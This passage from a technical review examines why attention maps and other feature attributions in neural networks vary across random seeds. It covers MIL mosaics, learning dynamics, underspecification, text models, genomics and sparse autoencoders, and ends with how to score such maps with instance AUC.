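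Each example shows that a failure is possible, but not how common it is. Pandey and colleagues also noticed that when an accurate model focused wrongly, its attention was usually spread over several segments. A user could check for this spread without knowing the right answer, although the check would miss some failures.

### Attention types on images and synthetic data

The researchers next compared several kinds of attention on mosaics of nine small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset. The foreground was a car, a plane or a bird, and the background photographs came from the other seven classes. They used 30,000 mosaics for training and 10,000 for testing. In a second dataset, each segment was only two numbers, and they used 3,000 mosaics for training and 3,000 for testing.

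The types of attention were:

- softmax, the usual kind;
- softmax with an entropy penalty, which adds a cost for spreading the weights widely;
- sparsemax, which can set weights to exactly zero;
- spherical softmax, which divides each squared score by the sum of the squared scores;
- hard attention, which passes only the segment with the highest weight to the classification network when it makes a prediction.

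They also tried averaging features from the focus network's last hidden layer instead of the raw segments. Most CIFAR results are averages of three runs, and most synthetic results are averages of five.

| Attention | What it averages | CIFAR accuracy | CIFAR FT | Synthetic accuracy | Synthetic FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Raw segments | 95.0% | 79.8% | 98.9% | 77.8% |
| Entropy penalty | Raw segments | 94.8% | 80.0% | 99.1% | 77.3% |
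| Sparsemax | Raw segments | 95.8% | 91.4% | 98.6% | 77.1% |
| Spherical softmax | Raw segments | 95.2% | 91.1% | 96.2% | 71.8% |
| Hard | Raw segments | 92.1% | 87.6% | 97.3% | 12.1% |
| Softmax | Features | 95.1% | 86.2% | 99.7% | 87.0% |
| Entropy penalty | Features | 95.4% | 83.6% | 99.9% | 87.9% |
| Sparsemax | Features | 94.2% | 85.5% | 99.8% | 87.2% |
| Spherical softmax | Features | 95.1% | 91.3% | 99.8% | 89.1% |
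| Hard | Features | 74.5% | 86.5% | 84.9% | 10.6% |

With raw CIFAR segments, sparsemax found the foreground in 91% of mosaics and softmax in 80%, though their accuracy differed by less than a point. But on the synthetic data, sparsemax was slightly worse than softmax, and spherical softmax was six points worse. Sparse attention can also be wrong. On CIFAR, the entropy penalty concentrated the weights but barely changed FT.

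Averaging features helped softmax on both datasets, but it lowered sparsemax's FT on CIFAR from 91% to 86%. With so few runs, some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

The most extreme apparent failure, hard attention's 97% accuracy with 12% FT on raw synthetic segments, doesn't fit the paper's prediction rule. If the classification network saw only the top segment, it would see background in 88% of the mosaics. Background segments carry no information about the label, so guessing from them could give the right answer in at most a third of all mosaics. Adding the 12% with correct focus gives a maximum accuracy of about 45%. The researchers may have computed accuracy or FT differently for this method, so the figure is weak evidence.

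Pandey and colleagues also tested a model that writes captions for photographs. When the model produced a word such as "dog", they compared its attention over 196 image patches with the box that annotators had drawn around the dog. The model had never seen these boxes in training, but the cosine similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match in proportions, averaged 0.54, compared with 0.24 for 20 randomly chosen patches.

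### Why attention can stop improving

Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2023), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Attention Networks*, examined how a classifier can succeed before attention is good. They fixed the weight α on the foreground segment, trained only the classification network, and measured how much a slightly higher α would reduce the loss. When α was moderately large, the loss still fell close to zero. Raising α further then had very little benefit, so a focus network trained alongside the classifier would have received little training signal to improve.

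They also solved a simplified version in which the foreground classes and the background point in entirely different directions. Three quantities describe the model: the weight α, the score v by which the foreground segment exceeds the background, and the strength u of the classifier. With C classes and m segments, they change as follows:

- α = eᵛ / (eᵛ + m − 1)
- du/dt = α / (e^(αu) + C − 1)
- dv/dt = ((C − 1)/C) · α(1 − α)u / (e^(αu) + C − 1)

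The product αu is the margin by which the right class beats the others. As this margin grows, e^(αu) makes the denominator of both rates very large, so learning slows sharply. With three classes, the denominator is 3 at the start and about 200 once the model gives the right class a probability of 99%. Attention then almost stops improving, whatever value α has reached.

How large α becomes depends on how fast attention learns compared with the classifier. We can study this by multiplying dv/dt by a ratio r. The table shows the weight on the foreground segment when the model assigns 99% probability to the right class, calculated from these equations for three classes and nine segments.

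| Speed of attention relative to classifier (r) | Starting weight 0.04 | Starting weight 0.11 (uniform) | Starting weight 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

All nine models make correct predictions with equal confidence, but the foreground segment ends up with about a quarter of the attention weight when attention is slow and nearly all of it when attention is fast. In this idealised setting, the segment's weight would eventually approach 1 in every case, but training normally ends long before that.

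A different loss can keep pushing attention toward the foreground. Vashisht and Ramaswamy tested one that classifies each segment separately and then averages the predicted probabilities. Background segments contain no information about the label, so this loss can't approach zero until nearly all the weight is on the foreground. On CIFAR mosaics of five segments, 62% of test mosaics had both a confident correct prediction and a high weight on the foreground, compared with 37% for ordinary attention. Accuracy differed much less, at 78% and 75%. However, this loss requires more computation because the classifier must run on every segment.

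*Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models* (Vashisht and Ramaswamy, 2026) extends the same researchers' theory to transformers, the networks behind modern language models. In a transformer layer, weights called the query-key circuit set attention, and weights called the output-value circuit turn the attended information into predictions. For a simplified one-layer model, Vashisht and Ramaswamy prove that the output-value strength grows in proportion to the logarithm of training time. Until attention is nearly saturated, the query-key strength grows in proportion to the square of that logarithm, multiplied by the ratio of the query-key learning rate to the output-value learning rate. In their simulations, the loss went to zero at every ratio, but attention stayed close to uniform at a ratio of 0.01 and focused almost entirely on the relevant words at a ratio of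 100.

They then tested the prediction on three text datasets in which annotators had marked the relevant words. They raised the learning rate of the query-key weights and left the rest unchanged:

| Dataset | Query-key learning rate | Test performance | Texts with most attention on relevant words |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (question answering) | 20 times higher | 56.1 → 56.9 | 12.7% → 43.0% |
| HateXplain (hate speech) | 30 times higher | 55.7 → 56.9 | 0% → 43.5% |
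| Subject-verb agreement | 100 times higher | 92.4 → 93.4 | 41.7% → 76.9% |

These are averages of five runs. Performance rose by at most about a point, while attention changed greatly, as the theory predicts. Vashisht and Ramaswamy caution that sharper attention may not be a faithful explanation.

The relative speed at which attention and the classifier learn may also help explain why some of Haab and colleagues' configurations were more dependable than others. They gave both the same learning rate, but that does not ensure equal progress. The 2026 paper proves that replacing one weight matrix with a product of two changes its effective learning rate during training. Configurations with different depths and layer sizes could therefore differ in how far attention progresses before the classifier succeeds, although Haab and colleagues did not test this.

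### How the seed changes the result

A seed sets the starting point of training, which matters most when attention learns slowly. In the calculation above, raising the starting weight on the foreground from 0.04 to 0.25 raised the final weight from 0.22 to 0.36 when attention was slow. At equal speeds, the final weight rose only from 0.88 to 0.90, because attention had time to correct a low starting weight. A configuration with slow attention should therefore produce maps that vary more between seeds, even if every seed reaches the same accuracy.

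When a task has several separate solutions, the seed can also affect which one training reaches. In the example where the focus network ignored class 2, it could perhaps have ignored class 1 or class 3 instead, or none. Once the classification network has adapted to one solution, changing the focus network alone would make predictions worse, so training can't easily move to another.

In those calculations, attention cannot move away from the foreground, because every mosaic contains a foreground segment and giving it more weight always helps. MIL also has negative bags. Giving key instances more weight lowers the loss in a positive bag, but in a negative bag the loss falls if instances that resemble key ones get less weight. If the negative bags have more influence on an update, they can push attention away from the key instances.

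Barnfield and colleagues give an exact condition for whether attention in their model turns towards the signal or away from it after two training steps on attention. The condition depends on the share of positive bags, the strength of the signal, the number of key instances, the size of the bag and the learning rates. If positive bags are in the minority, a high enough learning rate for the classifier's constant term prevents attention from turning away from the signal under the logistic loss. This is probably because the constant term then accounts for most bags being negative, so the negative bags affect attention less.

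This is the clearest theoretical explanation so far for inverted attention, but it doesn't fully explain Haab and colleagues' results. Barnfield and colleagues start all the weights at zero, so with enough data the settings determine the direction regardless of the seed. They also freeze attention after the second step, and longer training might correct the inversion. With random starting weights, the seed could plausibly determine the direction when the settings are borderline.

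*Asymptotic Signal Subspace Recovery in Softmax Attention Models* (Truong, 2026) studies a related model that learns without labels. Its theorem guarantees that attention finds the line along which informative instances differ from noise, but does not guarantee that attention points in the right direction along that line. The result is only an analogy for MIL, because MIL labels give some information about direction.

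Attention can also depend on when training stops. Ye and colleagues compared the attention on the same pathology slide after successive passes through the training data and found that it kept oscillating instead of settling. Two runs that stop at different times could therefore give different attention maps, even if both classify equally well.

### Ties at 100% accuracy

Model selection cannot correct any of this if the candidates have the same accuracy. In the July version of Haab and colleagues' paper, all five selected Gaussian MIL configurations reached 100%, so any choice among them must depend on something else, such as which came first in the list.

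A larger validation set might not help. A model with uniform attention on this task would misclassify about 3 in 100 billion bags, so no realistic validation set would reveal that its attention is useless. The inverted model from the earlier calculation is wrong on about 0.3% of bags, but it would have a 58% chance of classifying 200 validation bags perfectly.

Choosing by validation loss can break ties, since loss also depends on how confident the predictions are, but it may not favour better attention. In the table of learning speeds, all nine models have a loss of 0.01, although the weight on the foreground ranges from 0.22 to 0.999. A slightly lower loss could just mean that one classifier had trained for longer.

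When two models both have a near-perfect AUC, the one with the higher AUC can even have worse attention. Chraki and colleagues trained several models ten times each on the task with 8s and 9s that Hense and colleagues had used. TransMIL, a transformer-based model, had a bag-level AUC of 99.5%, compared with 99.1% for standard attention. The researchers also scored how well attention picked out the digits that supported the label, using the area under the precision-recall curve, for which 100% is perfect. TransMIL's attention was worse on average and varied far more between repetitions, scoring 81.6% with a standard deviation of 6.3 points, compared with 86.8% and 0.2 points for standard attention.

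### Underspecification

Unreliable attention is one case of a more general problem called underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that perform equally well on held-out data. If that performance is the only criterion, the choice among these models is arbitrary. A good model may be among them, but nothing ensures that the procedure returns it.

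One of their examples is a model of an epidemic. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. The values β = 0.5 and D = 5 give a growth rate of 0.3 per day, but so do β = 0.4 and D = 10, so both pairs fit the early case counts equally well. Yet an infected person would pass the disease to an average of 2.5 people in the first case and 4 in the second, so the epidemics would later develop very differently. Similarly, a model with good attention and one with useless attention may fit the bag labels equally well.

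Varying the seed can expose underspecification in large networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, that differed only in their seed. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, over 20 times as large. Accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict which copies would do better on the pixelated ones.

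The study tested predictions on unusual inputs, not attention. Its argument also applies to attention, because ordinary validation does not measure attention quality either. Attention is harder to check in one respect, because testing where it falls requires labels for the instances, whereas an altered image keeps its label and can be used to test predictions.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failures, in which the most accurate model has to rely on the wrong evidence. For example, a skin-cancer classifier may use the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious spots because the marks improve its accuracy on the training hospital's images. Every well-trained copy should then have the same fault. If some seeds give good attention and others don't, as in Haab and colleagues' experiments, underspecification is the better explanation. If every seed gives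 similarly poor attention, the cause may be the data, the loss or a network that can't represent the right answer, as in Pandey and colleagues' example with two linear networks.

More data does not necessarily solve the problem. *Normal Guidance is what Attention Needs* (Harvey, Loevlie and Hughes, 2026) used over 4 million slices from CT scans of the head, chest and abdomen. Radiologists had labelled every slice, but the researchers trained and selected their models using only labels for whole scans. On all three parts of the body, the fixed bell-shaped curve from the earlier head-scan benchmark located disease better than existing attention-based and transformer-based models.

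Harvey and colleagues also used slice labels to estimate how well the same kind of model could locate disease under the best conditions. The existing models scored far below that level on all three datasets. This suggests that the image features contained enough information to find the right slices, but that training on scan labels did not teach the models to attend to them. The study used only three random splits of each dataset, so it provides little evidence about how much attention would vary across many seeds.

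## Seed-to-seed differences in text models and in other kinds of explanation

Three years before Haab and colleagues published their study, researchers in language processing found that a text model's attention over tokens (words or parts of words) can change with the seed. Most text datasets have no labels for which tokens matter, so they could not compute an IAUC. Instead, they compared models with each other, which shows whether explanations agree but not whether they are right.

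### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, started the debate by testing two things that should hold if attention explains a model's predictions:

- Tokens with high weights should also rank high on other measures of importance.
- Moving the weights to other tokens should change the prediction.

They used ten datasets, including film reviews, news articles, tweets, hospital notes and questions about a text. Their main model first runs a recurrent network over the text in both directions, so each token's features also reflect the tokens around it. Attention then pools these features.

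To test the first expectation, they compared attention with two other measures. Gradients measure how sensitive the prediction is to a small change in a token, and leave-one-out scores measure how much the prediction changes when the token is removed. They measured how well attention agreed with each using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The average τ ranged from 0.11 to 0.50 for gradients and from 0.08 to 0.49 for leave-one-out scores, depending on the dataset and class. Even a τ of 0.5 means that two rankings order only 75% of token pairs the same way, compared with 50% by chance.

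To test the second expectation, they shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times and left the rest of the model unchanged. Many predictions barely changed, even when the original weights were concentrated on a few tokens. They also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that still gave nearly the same prediction, and very often found them. In one negative film review, the model gave much of its attention to the word "waste" and predicted a 1% probability that the review was positive. The prediction was still 1% when most of the weight was on other words, such as "was".

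Such alternatives exist because different sets of weights can produce the same score. A binary classifier of this kind turns the weighted average into a single score, which equals the weighted average of the scores that the tokens would get on their own. Suppose three tokens have scores of −3, −2 and −1. Putting all the weight on the middle token gives −2, and so does putting half on each of the other two. An average review in the IMDb film dataset has 179 tokens. Its weights have to sum to 1 and produce the same score, which leaves 177 dimensions in which they can vary without changing the prediction.

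One exception was a task in which the model had to decide from a hospital note whether the patient had diabetes. Shuffling the attention weights on positive notes often changed the prediction a lot. Jain and Wallace suggested that a few words, such as "diabetic", almost determine the answer, so the model needs to give them weight.

### How much variation is normal?

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the comparison with gradients and leave-one-out scores but disputed the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text. A model computes its weights for all texts with one set of parameters, so training might never produce a model that gives those alternatives. It was also unclear whether the alternatives were unusual, because no one had measured how much attention normally differs between trained models.

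Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can offer one valid explanation without being the only one. This is a fair reply to the claim that attention explains nothing, but it doesn't help a doctor who sees a single map, because another equally valid map might have highlighted something else.

They first checked whether the models needed attention by retraining the recurrent model on six of the binary tasks with the attention weights fixed at uniform, then comparing F1 scores. F1 ranges up to a perfect score of 1 and combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives that the model finds.

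| Dataset | Average length in tokens | F1 with learned attention | F1 with uniform attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes (hospital notes) | 1,858 | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anemia (hospital notes) | 2,188 | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 179 | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| SST (single sentences) | 19 | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| 20 Newsgroups (hockey or baseball) | 115 | 0.942 | 0.934 |
| AG News (world or business) | 36 | 0.964 | 0.960 |

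In the last three tasks, learning the attention weights raised F1 by less than 0.01, so an ordinary average worked almost as well, as in the Gaussian MIL task. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that such datasets can't be used to test whether attention explains predictions, because the model hardly needs it. They dropped the two news datasets and kept SST as a borderline case.

They then trained eight models with different initialisation seeds to see how much attention changes without deliberate manipulation. On SST, attention was surprisingly stable. On Diabetes, attention on negative notes already varied fairly arbitrarily across seeds, so the very different weights that Jain and Wallace had constructed for those notes seemed less remarkable.

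This result weakens Jain and Wallace's argument but gives people who use attention to explain models a new reason to worry. Ordinary retraining produces alternative attention patterns, so they no longer have to be constructed artificially.

The two datasets also show that a gain over the uniform baseline does not predict stability. Learned attention helped most on Diabetes, where it was partly unstable, and helped little on SST, where it was stable. The instability on Diabetes probably arises because negative notes contain no word that proves the diagnosis is absent, whereas positive notes often contain a word that reveals it. Negative notes therefore resemble negative bags in MIL, which have no key instance for attention to find. Length may also matter, because attention can differ in far more ways over 1,858 tokens than over 19.

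### Testing attention weights in a simpler network

Wiegreffe and Pinter also devised a way to test whether attention weights contain useful information when nobody has labelled the important tokens:

1. Train an ordinary attention model and record its weights for every text.
2. Build a simpler network that processes each token on its own, with no access to the tokens around it.
3. Train this network to classify the texts, but make it average its tokens with the recorded weights.
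4. Compare its F1 with that of the same network using other weights.

For comparison, they used uniform weights, weights that the simple network learned itself, and weights from an adversarial model trained with a modified loss that rewards attention unlike the ordinary model's. The adversarial model's attention was less extreme than the alternatives Jain and Wallace had found, because a single model had to produce the weights for every text.

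| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple network's own attention | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Ordinary attention model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four datasets, the simple network performed better with the ordinary model's attention weights than with uniform weights or weights it learned itself. The ordinary weights therefore carry information about which tokens matter that a different network can use. The adversarial weights were much worse than the ordinary ones on three datasets, but just as good on Anemia, so the test could not separate two very different sources of attention on that dataset.

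The test comes closer to measuring whether attention is true to the data than whether it is faithful to the model. Attention weights can help another network find informative words without showing how the original model used those words. The test may also undervalue attention to words that matter only in context, such as "not", because the simple network can't connect them to their neighbours. The results come from one ordinary model per dataset, so they don't show whether models trained with other seeds would have scored equally well.

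### Ten seeds and three kinds of explanation

Madhyastha and Jain (a different Jain) focused on the seed in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019). They trained recurrent and convolutional networks with attention, mostly on the same datasets, using ten seeds for each setting. In one example, two convolutional models with identical settings but different seeds classified a sentence correctly and with high confidence, but gave most of their attention to completely different words.

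On average, 40–60% of the most important units, such as words, differed between seeds. The paper compares the top 20% of tokens in two runs using the Jaccard distance, which is the share of tokens in either list that are not in both. If the 40–60% is a Jaccard distance, two lists share about 57–75% of their tokens. If it is the share of a list that changes, they share 40–60%. Either way, the runs agree much more than two random lists, which would share only 20% of their tokens. But a reader who treats every highlighted word as important would often draw different conclusions from different runs.

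Attention was least stable on Diabetes and among the most stable on SST, as Wiegreffe and Pinter also found. The recurrent models were somewhat less stable than the convolutional ones. Madhyastha and Jain repeated the comparison with 100 seeds on SST, AG News and IMDb and saw similar patterns.

The study also tested gradients and LIME, two explanation methods that don't rely on attention weights. LIME alters the input many times and fits a simple linear model to the resulting predictions. Both methods' explanations changed with the seed in much the same way as attention did.

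LIME's explanations also changed between seeds. Because LIME uses only inputs and predictions, this suggests that the models themselves respond to different words. A change in attention weights alone could mean that the models use the same words in the same way but spread the weights differently. Some of LIME's variation may come from its own random alterations of the text, but gradients also varied, and they have no such randomness. Even a perfectly faithful explanation could therefore change from run to run, because the model it describes has changed.

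### Averaging a network's parameters during training

Madhyastha and Jain proposed a remedy called aggressive stochastic weight averaging. The "weights" in this name are all the network's parameters, not its attention weights. The method works within a single training run:

1. At every update, add the current parameters to a running average that covers the whole run so far.
2. At the end of each pass through the data, replace the network's parameters with this average.
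3. Start the next pass from there.

The older method it builds on usually starts averaging only once a network is mostly trained. Averaging from the beginning makes training more conservative, because each pass starts from parameters that reflect all the earlier updates. A second variant updates the average only when the parameters have moved further than usual, and gave similar results.

The table shows test accuracy in percent for the first variant, with the standard deviation over ten seeds.

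| Dataset | Convolutional | With averaging | Recurrent | With averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 89.8 ± 0.79 | 90.2 ± 0.25 | 89.1 ± 1.34 | 90.2 ± 0.32 |
| Diabetes | 87.4 ± 2.26 | 85.9 ± 0.25 | 87.7 ± 1.44 | 87.7 ± 0.60 |
| SST | 82.0 ± 1.01 | 82.5 ± 0.39 | 81.9 ± 1.11 | 82.0 ± 0.60 |
| Anemia | 90.6 ± 0.98 | 91.9 ± 0.20 | 91.6 ± 0.49 | 91.8 ± 0.34 |
| AG News | 95.5 ± 0.23 | 96.0 ± 0.11 | 95.5 ± 0.32 | 96.1 ± 0.17 |
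| Tweets about drug reactions | 84.6 ± 2.65 | 84.4 ± 0.54 | 84.7 ± 1.79 | 83.8 ± 0.45 |

Averaging cut the standard deviation of accuracy by an average of 72% for the convolutional models and about 55% for the recurrent models. Mean accuracy usually stayed the same or rose slightly. The largest loss was on Diabetes, where the convolutional models' mean accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.9%. This difference is only about twice its standard error, because each method had ten runs and the original models' accuracy varied so much.

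Attention became more consistent too. In one comparison, the average difference between the attention of two runs, measured by relative entropy, fell by about 60%. Gradient and LIME explanations also agreed more.

None of this shows that the explanations improved. Madhyastha and Jain had no labels for important words, so they could measure only agreement, and a method can make runs agree by giving them all the same fault. In the extreme case, uniform attention would make any two runs match perfectly while explaining nothing. A study with known key instances would be needed to test whether averaging raises the IAUC or just makes a poor map more repeatable.

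### Explanations without attention

Results for gradients and LIME suggest that explanations other than attention also depend on the seed. Research in biology provides further evidence from networks without attention.

Reynolds and Pan (2025), in *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics*, trained ten networks to predict height from more than half a million genetic variants, using data from about 300,000 participants in the UK Biobank, a large medical database. The networks had the same architecture and hyperparameters but different initial values and data orders. They measured each variant's importance with saliency (plain gradients), Gradient SHAP, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, which all rely on how the output responds to changes in the input. For each network, they averaged each variant's importance over a test set of about 33,000 people.

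They divided the standard deviation of each variant's importance across the ten networks by its mean. The median ratio was between 0.38 and 0.46, depending on the method, so a typical variant with an average importance of 100 would have a standard deviation of about 40 across networks. They also trained five networks with two hidden layers and five with four. The ranges below cover each method with and without SmoothGrad, which averages explanations over slightly noisy copies of the input.

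| Hidden layers | Networks | Saliency | Other three methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 0.29–0.32 | 0.33–0.34 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.38–0.41 | 0.43–0.46 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.36–0.40 | 0.42–0.44 |

Reynolds and Pan concluded that stability depends mainly on the explanation method rather than on network depth. Their results only partly support this. Saliency was the most stable method at every depth, but going from two layers to three changed the ratio at least as much as changing the method did, although five networks tend to show slightly less spread than ten.

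The median covers every variant, and most of them probably have little effect on height. So it doesn't show how stable the few top-ranked variants are, which are the ones a geneticist would follow up.

A stable method can also miss real effects. In a separate test, Reynolds and Pan planted 400 artificial variants with known effects and trained one more network. Every method ranked all 100 variants with simple additive effects in the top 1%. But the methods ranked only 1% to 24% of the variants with recessive effects, which appear only when a person has two copies of the variant, in the top 1%. Saliency, the most stable method, ranked 15–16% of them there.

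Claborne, Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics*, looked at rankings directly. They used two datasets, with 60 and 120 samples, of proteins, lipids and metabolites measured in human lung cells, some infected with influenza. Their networks processed each type of molecule separately before combining the results. They trained ten networks for each setting and ranked the molecules with SHAP, a common way of dividing credit for a prediction among the input features. Every update used all the training samples, so the differences between runs came from the initial values and dropout, not from data order.

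The molecules with the best average ranks usually ranked high, but they sometimes fell from the top 1% to around the middle. Others ranked near the bottom in most runs but occasionally near the top, so a researcher who trained only one network could easily pick one of them as a candidate for further study.

Predictive performance revealed little about these seed-to-seed differences. On the easier task of telling infected from uninfected cells, all the networks in one experiment classified the held-out samples perfectly. The selected molecules were also useful for prediction. On a harder task with several classes, Claborne and colleagues trained a random forest on only the top 10% of molecules. Its average AUC was 0.75 or 0.71, depending on how the network had combined the data types, while the networks themselves averaged 0.71 and 0.76, respectively.

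The likely reason is redundancy. If many molecules change together during an infection, a network can rely on any of several groups of them, and the seed affects which group it uses. This is the same underspecification that occurs with instances, but here it involves molecules. Claborne and colleagues recommend training several networks and looking at the whole distribution of each molecule's ranks.

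The most extreme result comes from a dataset of 13 coral samples with 90,579 measurements each. Victor (2026), in *What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?*, trained networks on it to tell heat-stressed coral from the rest. The measurements were of four types, and one method kept those with the highest saliency within each type after a short period of training. Victor compared the selections with a stability index that is 0 for random selection and 1 for identical selections.

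| Type of measurement | Saliency, new seed | Saliency, new training samples | t-test, new seed | t-test, new training samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene activity | 0.06 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Proteins | 0.00 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Metabolites | 0.00 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Microbes | 0.02 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

When the seed changed, saliency selected almost entirely different measurements, with no more overlap than chance would give. It was more consistent when the seed stayed the same and the training samples changed. The selection therefore depended more on the network's random starting values than on the coral. Victor attributes this to the short training, which moved the network only slightly from those values.

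The t-test compares the averages of the two groups and uses no seed, so its score of 1.00 is automatic. The comparison across new training samples is more informative, and there the t-test was still far more stable than saliency.

Accuracy again did not reveal the problem. When the method selected the same number of measurements of each type, networks trained on the saliency selection had an average AUC of 0.927, and those trained on random selections had 0.936. The study did not find a significant difference. A researcher could have reported the saliency list as biomarkers for heat stress and cited the high AUC as support.

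Victor drew stronger conclusions in three earlier versions of the paper, but withdraws them in this one. Those versions used a validation set of one sample to decide when to stop training, and AUC is undefined for a single sample. The code recorded it as 0.5 every time, so the baseline model was always tested after only one training step.

The coral study used one colony and very brief training, so its result is a warning about small datasets rather than an estimate of how much explanations usually vary. The height networks were trained for much longer on data from hundreds of thousands of participants, and their explanations varied less. But the two studies used different measures, so we can't tell from their figures how much of the difference is due to the amount of data.

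Some summaries of explanations are much more stable. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) studied classifiers for chest X-rays, brain scans and photographs of faces. They divided each image into regions, ranked the regions by their importance to the model, and took each region's median rank over the test set. To find out whether a model was using sex as a shortcut for its main task, they correlated its ranking with that of a model that predicted the person's sex. They report that these correlations were stable across seeds.

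The map of any one image may still have been unstable, because a median over many images can hide large differences between individual maps. The networks also started from parameters already trained on ordinary photographs, which reduces the effect of the seed. Averaging over many examples does not always produce stable results. Reynolds and Pan averaged over 33,000 people and still found considerable variation between networks.

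### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder, a newer kind of explanation, is a second network that researchers train, with its own random seed, on the internal activations of a model they want to understand. It represents each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers call these directions features and try to name each one by looking at the inputs that activate it, which might all concern cats, for example.

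In the studies above, a new seed changed both the model and its explanation. Here only the autoencoder is retrained, so differences in its features can't come from changes in the model. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that often fewer than half of the features recur when the seed changes. Common features with a clear meaning tend to be stable, while rare or very specific ones vary a lot. They recommend reporting stability across seeds alongside the usual measure of how accurately the autoencoder reconstructs activations.

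The count of recurring features depends on how recurrence is defined. Earlier work usually matched features whose directions were similar. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether matched features also have the same effect on the model's output. Li trained five autoencoders with different seeds on one layer of an image model and paired each sampled feature with its closest match in each of the other autoencoders. Li then measured how the output changed when the feature was removed, and how it changed when the match was removed instead. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the change from removing the original feature.

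| Image model and layer | Features in each autoencoder | Pairs that passed | Features that passed in all four other autoencoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 304 of 2,560 (12%) | 50 of 640 (8%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,057 of 2,560 (41%) | 211 of 640 (33%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 1,790 of 2,560 (70%) | 368 of 640 (58%) |

These shares are far above chance, since no pair passed when Li shuffled the matches at random. But similar features did not always have similar effects. In layer 6 of DINOv2, 512 pairs agreed closely both in their directions and in what activated them, but 208 of them failed. Dictionary size also seems to matter. In layer 11 of DINOv2, 70% of pairs passed when the autoencoders had 3,072 features, compared with 41% when they had 6,144.

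Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, they propose that a language model's representations have a fixed set of basic features, and that larger autoencoders recover more of them, starting with the most common. They tested this on two models that turn text into lists of numbers. About 70% of the features in autoencoders with roughly 4,000 features had a match in every larger autoencoder, the largest of which had about 131,000. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their features.

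These tests varied the size of the autoencoder and its training data, so they don't directly measure the effect of the seed. They don't contradict the lower figures. If autoencoders learn the most common features first, those features should recur across seeds while the rarer ones change, as Barez and colleagues describe. A single training run would then be fairly reliable for finding common features, but a researcher looking for a rare one would need to check that it appears again with another seed.

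## How to score the explanations from repeated runs

Training one configuration with many seeds produces one attention map per seed for each bag. An evaluator who knows which instances are key can score each map separately. Without instance labels, the evaluator can only measure how well the maps agree. Neither approach shows whether a map reflects what its model computed. Testing that requires changing the input and recording how the prediction responds.

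Suppose a positive bag has six instances, of which A and B are key, and three runs give these attention weights:

| Instance | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (key) | 0.40 | 0.190 | 0.145 |
| B (key) | 0.20 | 0.180 | 0.155 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.170 | 0.160 |
| D | 0.08 | 0.160 | 0.170 |
| E | 0.05 | 0.155 | 0.180 |
| F | 0.02 | 0.145 | 0.190 |

Run 1 has concentrated attention. Runs 2 and 3 are nearly uniform, and they rank the instances in exactly opposite orders.

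### Instance AUC

The IAUC is the average score over all pairs of one key instance and one unimportant instance. A pair scores 1 if the key instance has more weight, ½ if the weights are equal and 0 otherwise.

The bag has 2 × 4 = 8 pairs. In run 1, A has more weight than each of the four unimportant instances, and B has more weight than three of them but less than C. The IAUC is therefore 7/8 = 0.875. Run 2 scores 1 and run 3 scores 0.

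Haab and colleagues chose the IAUC because it depends only on the order of the attention weights. Accuracy and F1 require a cut-off between important and unimportant instances, and there is no natural place to put it because the weights are not probabilities that an instance is important.

A drawback of IAUC is that it ignores the size of the weights. Run 2 has a perfect IAUC even though its largest weight is only 1.3 times its smallest, a difference that a reader of the raw weights would hardly notice. It helps to also report how concentrated the weights are, for example by dividing the largest weight by the uniform weight, which gives 2.4 for run 1 and 1.1 for run 2.

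Run 3 has the worst possible IAUC, 0, but it separates the key instances from the others perfectly. Reversing its ranking would raise the IAUC to 1, and a few labelled bags might be enough to show that this is needed. If a run has an IAUC of 0.5, reversing its ranking leaves the IAUC at 0.5.

A failure threshold such as 0.65 groups these two kinds of map together, and an average can hide both. Two runs with IAUCs of 1 and 0 have the same mean as two runs at 0.5. An evaluator should therefore show the IAUC of every run, as Haab and colleagues did in their histograms.

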